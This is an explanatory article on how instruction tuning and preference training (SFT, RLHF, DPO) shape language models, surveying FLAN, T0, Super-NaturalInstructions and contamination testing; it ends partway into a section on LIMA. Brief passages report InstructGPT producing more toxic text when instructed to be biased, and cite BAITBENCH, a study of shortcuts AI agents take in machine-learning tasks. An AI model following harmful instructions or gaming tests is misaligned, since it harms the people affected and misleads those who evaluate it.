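# Instruction tuning and human-preference training: what each stage does to performance on new tasks and to misaligned behaviour

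## The two training stages and how each changes a model

A language model takes a passage of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code, training it only to predict the next token. The result, called a base model, is fluent and widely informed but does not reliably do what a person asks.

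Two further stages usually turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on target responses so that it becomes more likely to produce them. SFT on good responses to instructions is usually called instruction tuning. In preference training, developers then collect judgements of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, and use them to train the model further. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes this order as standard. It became standard through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 and announced in January 2022.

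### One request through the stages

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, compared the new model with GPT-3 on a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published sample, GPT-3 wrote more requests instead of an explanation, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

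GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation of the text. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is guessing the pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage". On a webpage, such a request could easily be part of a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because pretraining rewards the model for capturing the statistics of language, while the user has a particular goal.

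A base model may have the relevant knowledge even when it responds poorly to a request. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training (everything after pretraining), Lambert gives the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which went through post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Base models can also do some of what users ask. GPT-3 could do many tasks with a carefully built prompt, and Lambert notes that newer base models are becoming more flexible because of changes in their training data.

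OpenAI's moon-landing sample doesn't include an answer from a model trained with SFT alone. An exercise in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the textbook that accompanies Lambert's course, shows this middle step. The reader trains a small open base model, OLMo 2 1B, on about 10,000 demonstrations and prints its responses to a fixed set of prompts every 50 updates. According to the chapter, the model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, and after a few hundred updates it answers concisely and stops.

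An instruction-tuned model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old would probably try, but it might explain it badly. Suppose it can produce two answers. Answer A says that people flew to the moon in a rocket, walked about and came home. Answer B gives a correct account of lunar modules and orbital manoeuvres. Both have the general form of a response to the request, but only A suits a six-year-old. Preference training works on differences of this kind, and the formulas below use the same two answers.

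### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training makes smaller. For SFT on one prompt and its target response it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(s_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(s_2 \mid x, s_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(s_n \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ are the $n$ tokens of the target response. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. Each expression after "log" is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The full loss sums this formula over all the examples. Logarithms are natural throughout. A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training puts most pressure on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

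Instruction tuning applies the pretraining loss to different text. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users type. They also wrap every message in special markers that identify its author as the system, the user or the assistant. The system message carries background instructions, such as the date or a persona. The last marker in a prompt opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there until it produces an end marker. A good part of the visible change from base model to assistant, including stopping at the end of a response, comes from this format.

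SFT also changes the parameters in smaller steps than pretraining does. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* reports that the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, is typically 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT.

The formula scores the response one token at a time, and a comma counts as much as the word that determines whether the answer is true. It scores each token given the demonstrator's earlier tokens, not the model's own, so if the model tends to go wrong in its second sentence in a way that no demonstrator would, SFT never trains it on what to do next.

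### From comparisons to RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. To train it, people compare responses. The standard assumption about their choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,\,y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,\,y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(x,\,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

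The preferred or "winning" response is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

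where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset of comparisons, $\mathcal{D}$. If the labeller preferred answer A and the reward model scores it one point above B, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model puts B one point ahead, the loss is 1.31.

Only the difference between rewards matters, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model overfit in a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled together, so the team kept every pair from one prompt in the same training step.

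With the reward model fixed, the language model becomes the thing to train. The objective, which training now makes larger, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model itself writes the response. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from that copy:

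$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the training program subtracts the penalty from the score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the model's parameters. Ordinary gradient descent on the score does not work because tokens are discrete choices, so the score does not vary smoothly with them.

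Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also write down the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

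$\pi^*$ is the best possible model under the objective, $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by $e$, about 2.7, when $\beta = 1$, and by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, when $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, small differences in score therefore have a large effect on the odds, even when those differences are errors of the reward model. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value from one project may not suit another.

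Ouyang and colleagues added an optional third term to the objective, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$. This term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, drawn from $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}$, to guard against losing ability on other tasks.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the solution above and solve it for the reward:

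$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward quantity is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ are equal and cancel. The model under training then takes the place of $\pi^*$. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under that model and its probability under the reference model:

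$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is again the dataset of comparisons and the other symbols keep their meanings. The quantity $\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$ is the margin by which the model, relative to its starting point, favours the chosen response over the rejected one.

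Suppose, for example, that $\beta = 0.1$ and training has changed the log-probability of the chosen answer, A, by $+2$ and that of answer B by $-3$. A is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and B about one-twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero, so the margin was 0 and the loss was $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

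Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. In the example, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ falls from 0.5 at the start to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

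The loss depends only on the margin, so changes of $-2$ for answer A and $-7$ for answer B also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer is now only about one-seventh as probable as it was. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), from researchers at Princeton, calls this effect likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, and in bad cases the paper found it going to responses with the opposite meaning. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that the preferred answers have become more likely, and anyone running the stage should track the two log-probabilities separately.

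### Imitation and comparison

SFT trains a model to imitate good responses, which someone has to write, by raising their probability. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of other responses must fall, but the developer can't choose which ones become less likely. For example, if the base model tends to tell children that the astronauts found cheese on the moon, a thousand good demonstrations may make that claim less likely, but none of them marks it as wrong.

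A comparison can mark the cheese answer as wrong. If that answer is the rejected response in a pair, DPO makes that specific response less likely. RLHF uses the reward score instead. PPO estimates the reward that a prompt usually earns, then makes responses that beat the estimate more likely and those that fall short less likely. The feedback applies to the whole response, not to each token's match with an example answer. Comparisons also suit qualities that are easier to recognise than to produce or define. Lambert gives the example of poetry, where far more people can pick the better of two poems than can write a masterpiece.

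RLHF and DPO also differ in whose text the model trains on. RLHF uses responses that the current model has just written, so the scores reflect the mistakes it makes now. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. These pairs may come from the SFT model, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, or from another model, in which case the rejected responses may contain errors that the model being trained would never make. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the preferred responses and use the resulting model as the reference.

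The two stages can overlap in practice. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses per prompt, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest, and run SFT on those. The loss is pure imitation, but the responses being imitated were selected using human preferences. A team that credits an improvement to "SFT" or "preference data" therefore has to specify whether it means the loss or how the responses were selected.

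According to Lambert, AI models now provide much of the feedback that is still called human feedback. Developers also often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to, for example, a mathematics problem, and human preference plays no part.

### Two kinds of instruction data

The SFT loss does not depend on where the target responses come from, and researchers have used "instruction tuning" to mean training on two quite different kinds of data.

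Task-collection data consists of existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions and answers. For example, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative becomes a series of requests to say whether a review is favourable, each with a one-word answer. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are the best-known collections. Both were built mainly to test whether training a model on many tasks would improve its performance on tasks it had not been trained on.

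Assistant demonstrations are responses, written by people or another model, to the kinds of requests users make. One illustrative prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. This request has no single correct answer, and the demonstration sets the tone, length and level of detail as well as the content.

The two kinds of instruction-tuning data overlap less than their shared name suggests. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the main tasks in task collections, made up only about 18% of what customers asked of OpenAI's models, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Task datasets tend to contain problems that a program can mark. A result about "instruction tuning" from one kind of data may therefore not hold for the other.

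### New tasks and misaligned outputs

A model does a task *zero-shot* when the prompt gives an instruction but no worked examples, and *few-shot* when the prompt also includes a few examples. A task is *unseen* if the fine-tuning data included no datasets of that task type. For example, if the data included film reviews to sort into positive and negative, then sorting product reviews is not an unseen task, even though the product reviews are a new dataset.

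"Zero-shot" and "unseen" are independent terms, since a model can do a familiar task zero-shot. The model may also have met something similar to an "unseen" task many times in pretraining. New prompts are a weaker test than unseen tasks. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mostly on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. This tests whether the model can handle requests from new people, but many of those requests were of familiar types.

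A *misaligned output* is one that departs from what the user or developer intends, such as a fabrication, a toxic reply or help with harm. Ouyang and colleagues count both explicit intentions, like following the instruction, and implicit ones, like staying truthful. The term describes outputs, not motives, so they measured truthfulness rather than honesty. Measuring honesty would require comparing a statement with what the model "believes", which they could not observe. Whether an output is misaligned also depends on context. Toxic text is a failure in a customer-service chat but may be exactly what a researcher needs to train a toxicity filter. The team at first asked labellers whether outputs were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how the outputs would be used. They asked instead about narrower properties, such as whether a response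 denigrated a protected group.

Following instructions can conflict with behaving well. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size, because training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The same conflict appeared in the labelling rules, which had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

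## Instruction tuning and tasks held out of training

To test whether training on many tasks helps a model with a new one, researchers must first decide what counts as new. They have defined it differently, and a good score means more under some definitions than under others.

### Holding out a task type

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used a strict definition. Their model, FLAN, started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. The procedure has six steps:

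1. Collect existing datasets and group them by task type. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).
2. Write several instruction templates for each dataset. A template is a fixed wording with gaps for the example's text. FLAN has ten per dataset, and up to three of them reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of a verdict on one.
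3. Choose one task type and remove all its datasets.
4. Tune the base model on the remaining datasets, putting each example into a randomly chosen template.
5. Test the tuned model on the removed type, using instructions alone.
6. Return to the base model and repeat with another type removed.

The last step makes the method compute-intensive, because each task type tested requires a separately tuned model. For FLAN, each tuning run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

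Earlier work had often held out only the test dataset. RTE and SNLI, for example, are both sets of inference problems. If a team holds out RTE but leaves in SNLI, the model still trains on thousands of examples of the same task, so a high score on RTE doesn't show that it can follow an unfamiliar instruction.

The strict version still depends on where one task type ends and the next begins. Wei and colleagues thought paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same) was close enough to inference to remove both together. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), who introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, disagreed and kept paraphrase data in training while testing on inference. They argued that inference runs in one direction and paraphrase in both, and one of them checked two inference datasets by hand and found almost no pairs that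 were also paraphrases. They held out sentence completion, which they considered harder to separate from inference. They also acknowledged that some of their question-answering datasets could contain questions involving inference or coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), and that checking every dataset was impractical.

### What FLAN gained

Zero-shot FLAN scored higher than zero-shot GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets, and higher than few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use whichever template did best on a small development set. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, was pretrained on almost five times as much text as GPT-3, so FLAN's higher scores can't be attributed to tuning alone.

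Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT itself avoids that problem, but the base model could barely follow FLAN's instructions. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued the English sentence with "after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore tested it with the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, which look more like ordinary text to be continued.

FLAN outscored its base model zero-shot on translation, trivia and inference, but adding worked examples to the base model's prompt nearly closed the gap on translation and trivia. On English-to-French translation, the base model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 11.2 zero-shot to 31.5 with five examples, compared with 32.9 for FLAN. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the base model rose from 18.4% to 55.1% with ten examples, compared with 55.0% for FLAN. Examples did not help the base model on the first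 part of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset where guessing gives 33%. It scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five, while FLAN averaged 47.7%.

Instruction tuning helped least on tasks that already resembled pretraining. Wei and colleagues examined seven commonsense and coreference tasks phrased as text to complete, and FLAN beat its base model on only three. Most of the losses were small. Scores fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande, a coreference test. Wei and colleagues argue that an instruction adds almost nothing when the task is to finish a sentence. Sanh and colleagues later found some support for this. When they removed the instructions from their HellaSwag prompts, T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. The same change made little difference on Winogrande.

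### What FLAN's gain depends on

Wei and colleagues varied the training data, the model's size and the instructions in separate experiments. In the first two, they held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering from memory, without a source text), and tuned the model on up to seven other types of task.

Average performance on the held-out types rose with the number of training types, with no sign of levelling off at seven, though adding sentiment analysis helped very little. The types with the most datasets were added first, so this result doesn't separate the effect of more types from the effect of more datasets. In a separate test with the same seven types, raising the number of datasets per type from one to four improved the average by almost 10%. Increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to ten had a negligible effect.

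The effect of instruction tuning depended heavily on model size. Tuning improved held-out performance at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggested one possible explanation, which they did not test: learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity and leave it worse at other tasks.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether the instructions themselves mattered by tuning some models without them. FLAN, which was tuned with instructions, averaged 55.2 across four held-out task types. A model tuned on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, but it was at a disadvantage because its inputs included instructions only at test time. A fairer control, with the task and dataset name before each input in both training and testing, averaged 47.0. The gap of about eight points between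 this control and FLAN is the better estimate of how much natural-language instructions added beyond practice on many tasks. On natural language inference, the control scored higher than FLAN, 60.2 to 56.2, largely because of one dataset with only 56 test examples.

### T0 and the wording of prompts

T0 came from BigScience, an open research project. Sanh and colleagues started from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, Google's family of text-to-text models, that had been trained further to continue text. They tuned one model on 39 datasets and tested it on four types of task that they had left out of training: inference, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). This design takes much less compute than FLAN's, but removes more task types from training at once.

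Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote the prompts, and the organisers encouraged variety. One prompt has the model imagine that it runs a question-and-answer website and must decide whether to merge two posts. T0 matched or beat every GPT-3 model on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, with about one-sixteenth as many parameters as the largest of them. Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score across all their prompts for a dataset, while GPT-3's published score came from a single prompt. They also ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten of their own prompts. The prompt that matched the one in the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to guessing.

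They also trained versions with fewer prompts per dataset. A single prompt per dataset produced a large part of the gain, raising the median on RTE from 51.8% to 79.2%. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as writing a question to fit an answer, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8, compared with the 5.7-prompt version. Adding training datasets had a less consistent effect on robustness. Going from 39 to 49 raised the median on all five datasets in that comparison but narrowed the spread on only one. A team that wants a model to tolerate different wordings therefore has more reason to vary its prompts than to add datasets.

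### Why FLAN and T0 disagreed about small models

T0 has 11 billion parameters and gained from tuning, while FLAN's 8-billion version lost. Sanh and colleagues also tuned a 3-billion version of T0 and reported that it improved too. Its results are mixed, as the median accuracies on the held-out datasets show:

| Dataset | Task type | Guessing | Untuned, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
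| StoryCloze | Sentence completion | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| COPA | Sentence completion | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| RTE | Inference | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| CB | Inference | 33 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, part 1 | Inference | 33 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, part 2 | Inference | 33 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, part 3 | Inference | 33 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
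| WSC | Coreference | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande | Coreference | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| WiC | Word sense | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter T0 clearly beats the untuned model on five datasets and scores close to chance on the other six. It improved on fewer tasks than the larger T0 did.

Sanh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the conflict. The first was that the base models differed. FLAN was built on LaMDA-PT, a decoder-only model, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. LaMDA-PT was pretrained to predict the next token. T0 was built on T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions and another writes the output. T5's main pretraining task was masked language modelling, or filling in spans removed from a text. The second explanation was that T0's prompts were more varied in length and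 style than FLAN's.

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) tested the first explanation by pretraining six combinations of architecture and objective on the same 168 billion tokens, then tuning them on T0's data. The decoder-only models had about 5 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, which roughly equalised the computation. Before tuning, decoder-only models trained on next-token prediction had the best zero-shot scores. After tuning, models pretrained by filling in gaps did significantly better. T0 therefore had a base model better suited to this kind of tuning. This doesn't explain why FLAN's smaller models scored lower after tuning than before it.

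Later work also weakened the idea that small models run out of capacity when tuned on many tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tuned T5 models of five sizes on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. At every size except the smallest, performance on held-out benchmarks kept rising up to the largest number of tasks. The second smallest, T5-Base, has roughly a quarter of a billion parameters, far fewer than the FLAN model that got worse after tuning on about 40 tasks. The result rules out a general capacity limit at 8 billion parameters, but decoder-only models like LaMDA-PT could still have one, since the T5 models are all encoder-decoders.

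The FLAN data must also have been usable for small models. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on it, and the model scored 41.4% zero-shot on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. The same model scored 46.1% when tuned on an enlarged version of T0's collection. This is consistent with T0's prompts having helped, but the two collections also contain different datasets.

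The choice of baseline probably contributed as well. Wei and colleagues tested the untuned LaMDA-PT models with prompts that suited them, and the held-out task types included commonsense completion, where even the largest FLAN gained little. Sanh and colleagues tested the untuned T5 with T0's own prompts, and on most datasets it did little better than guessing. Tuning could therefore lower the scores of FLAN's small models, while T5's scores had almost no room to fall. Both findings can be correct, but together they don't establish a minimum model size for instruction tuning. A team working with a small model should measure the effect on that model, against a baseline with prompts that suit it.

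### From dozens of tasks to more than a thousand

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) enlarged the experiment to 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They held out 12 types, which gave 119 English test tasks. They also removed any training task that drew on the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks. This step matters because one dataset can supply tasks of several types. For example, a question-answering dataset could provide a question-writing task for training and an answering task for the test, with the same passages in both.

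Their task definitions averaged 57 words, against eight for FLAN's. Prompts in the main tests also included two worked examples, so the results are few-shot. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on the English test tasks, compared with 30.2 for the T5 model it was trained from, 45.0 for GPT-3 and 52.1 for InstructGPT. A T5 model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, which gives an estimate of how much Tk-Instruct could still improve.

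T0, which had done well on its own tests, scored only 32.3, about two points above the untuned model. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that their instructions were too different in style from T0's prompts. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model support the idea that format matters. When trained only on definitions, the model scored 45.0 on definition-only prompts and 36.4 on prompts that contained only two examples. When trained only on examples, it scored 49.3 on example-only prompts and 22.4 on definition-only prompts. Training on both made it much more robust to changes in format. Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is therefore probably due in part to its training on the test's instruction format, even though the task types were unseen.

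Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised performance by roughly the same number of points. Performance levelled off at about 64 examples per task. Training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. T5-Large tuned on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 scored by the much bigger 3-billion-parameter model tuned on 128 tasks.

Also in 2022, Google researchers instruction-tuned a far larger base model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, to produce Flan-PaLM. They used 1,836 tasks, combining FLAN, T0's collection, Super-NaturalInstructions and some dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning data. Longpre and colleagues describe the results as state of the art. They then studied the data on T5 models, where they could change one part of it at a time.

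On MMLU, held-out performance again rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Performance on tasks included in training peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell somewhat, though it fell less in larger models. "Held out" has a weaker meaning here than it did for FLAN, because Longpre and colleagues kept MMLU out of training but included plenty of other question answering, some of it multiple-choice. Their curve therefore shows that more tasks help with new questions, but it is weaker evidence that they help with new types of task.

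The number of tasks in a collection is also a poor guide to its value. When Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different collections, Super-NaturalInstructions gave 35.6% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for FLAN's 62 datasets, despite having more tasks. The full Flan-PaLM collection gave 50.3%. This fell to 41.7% without the reversed tasks and to 47.3% without prompts containing worked examples, although the test was zero-shot. The T5 tuned on the full collection also did slightly better than OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model tuned on largely the same tasks. Longpre and colleagues thought the templates and the mixture of prompt formats were the tuning differences most likely to explain this, but the models also differed in pretraining and architecture.

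All these tests use kinds of tasks that researchers had already turned into datasets. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did worse on real users' requests when tuned on FLAN and T0 data than when trained on assistant demonstrations.

### Testing current models

FLAN's design controls which data a model is trained on during tuning, but not during pretraining. Sanh and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which are in effect training data for closed-book question answering. They suspected that such material explains much of base models' zero-shot ability.

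Both teams looked for test examples in their pretraining text. Sanh and colleagues found matches for about 9% of the HellaSwag examples and for 5% of the sentences the model has to judge in RTE. Wei and colleagues rescored FLAN on the examples with no overlap. Its score dropped by more than 1% on only two datasets, excluding a few that had almost no such examples. Checks like these can find copied test items, but not whether the pretraining text contained other examples of the same task.

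More recent evidence shows how much of a task's format a model can learn before any tuning. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at stating facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could complete sentences and fill in blanks after about 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000 and handle multiple choice after 99,000. It learned to judge whether a statement is true much later, in the third stage of pretraining. Developers can also change what a base model does well by adjusting the last part of its pretraining. As *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) discusses, Blakeney and colleagues raised scores on certain tasks by adding more text from the relevant domain at that point. If a model has already learned to answer multiple-choice questions in pretraining, removing them from its tuning data does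 not make them an unseen task in any strong sense.

The base model's score therefore matters more than it did for FLAN. A team should take the checkpoint from just before tuning and test it on the same tasks, both zero-shot and with worked examples, using prompts that suit it. Both tests matter because FLAN's translation score was 21.7 points above its base model's zero-shot score, but only 1.4 points above the same model's score with five examples.

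Copied test items have become harder to find as well. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, reviews several ways a test can leak. Developers may train directly on its questions, on paraphrases that a search for matching text will miss, or on a dataset derived from the benchmark. They may also use the same held-out test repeatedly to choose between versions of a model, and so fit the model to the test without training on it. Sanh and colleagues avoided this last problem by using only the training tasks to choose their checkpoint.

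*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on agents that work through a computer's command line, describes a more thorough search. It compares all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using full task descriptions, and looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is a good standard for a tuning set of that size. However, the search covers only the training tasks, and a team that starts from someone else's base model usually can't search the pretraining data at all. In that case, test tasks written after the base model's training data was collected are the safer choice.

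New tasks still need a known relationship to the training tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. Each training task teaches some of the rules of a shared business environment, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. An improvement might come from copying if the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, and a lack of improvement would be weak evidence about the agent's ability to learn if the training and test tasks had nothing in common. *GDPevo* therefore specifies which parts of each test score depend on something in training, what knowledge should carry over and what changes. Recording the same information for instruction tuning would make results on held-out tasks easier to interpret than just labelling the tasks "unseen".

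## How much instruction data is needed, and what the model learns from it

In 2023, while task collections were growing, researchers at Meta and three universities reported that training on just 1,000 examples could produce a competitive assistant. Their explanation, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, was that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

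The argument for this view has four premises:

1. A small set of good demonstrations can turn a strong base model into an assistant.
2. Tuning leaves most of the model's token choices unchanged, and the changes mainly concern style.
3. A base model can already tell which response belongs to which instruction.
4. More tuning adds little knowledge or skill.

A model that can become an assistant with little data might still learn a great deal from more. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that more tuning adds little, which is the claim with the most evidence against it.

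### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's first Llama base model, using only SFT on 1,000 examples. These were 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and 200 answers written by the researchers. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts.

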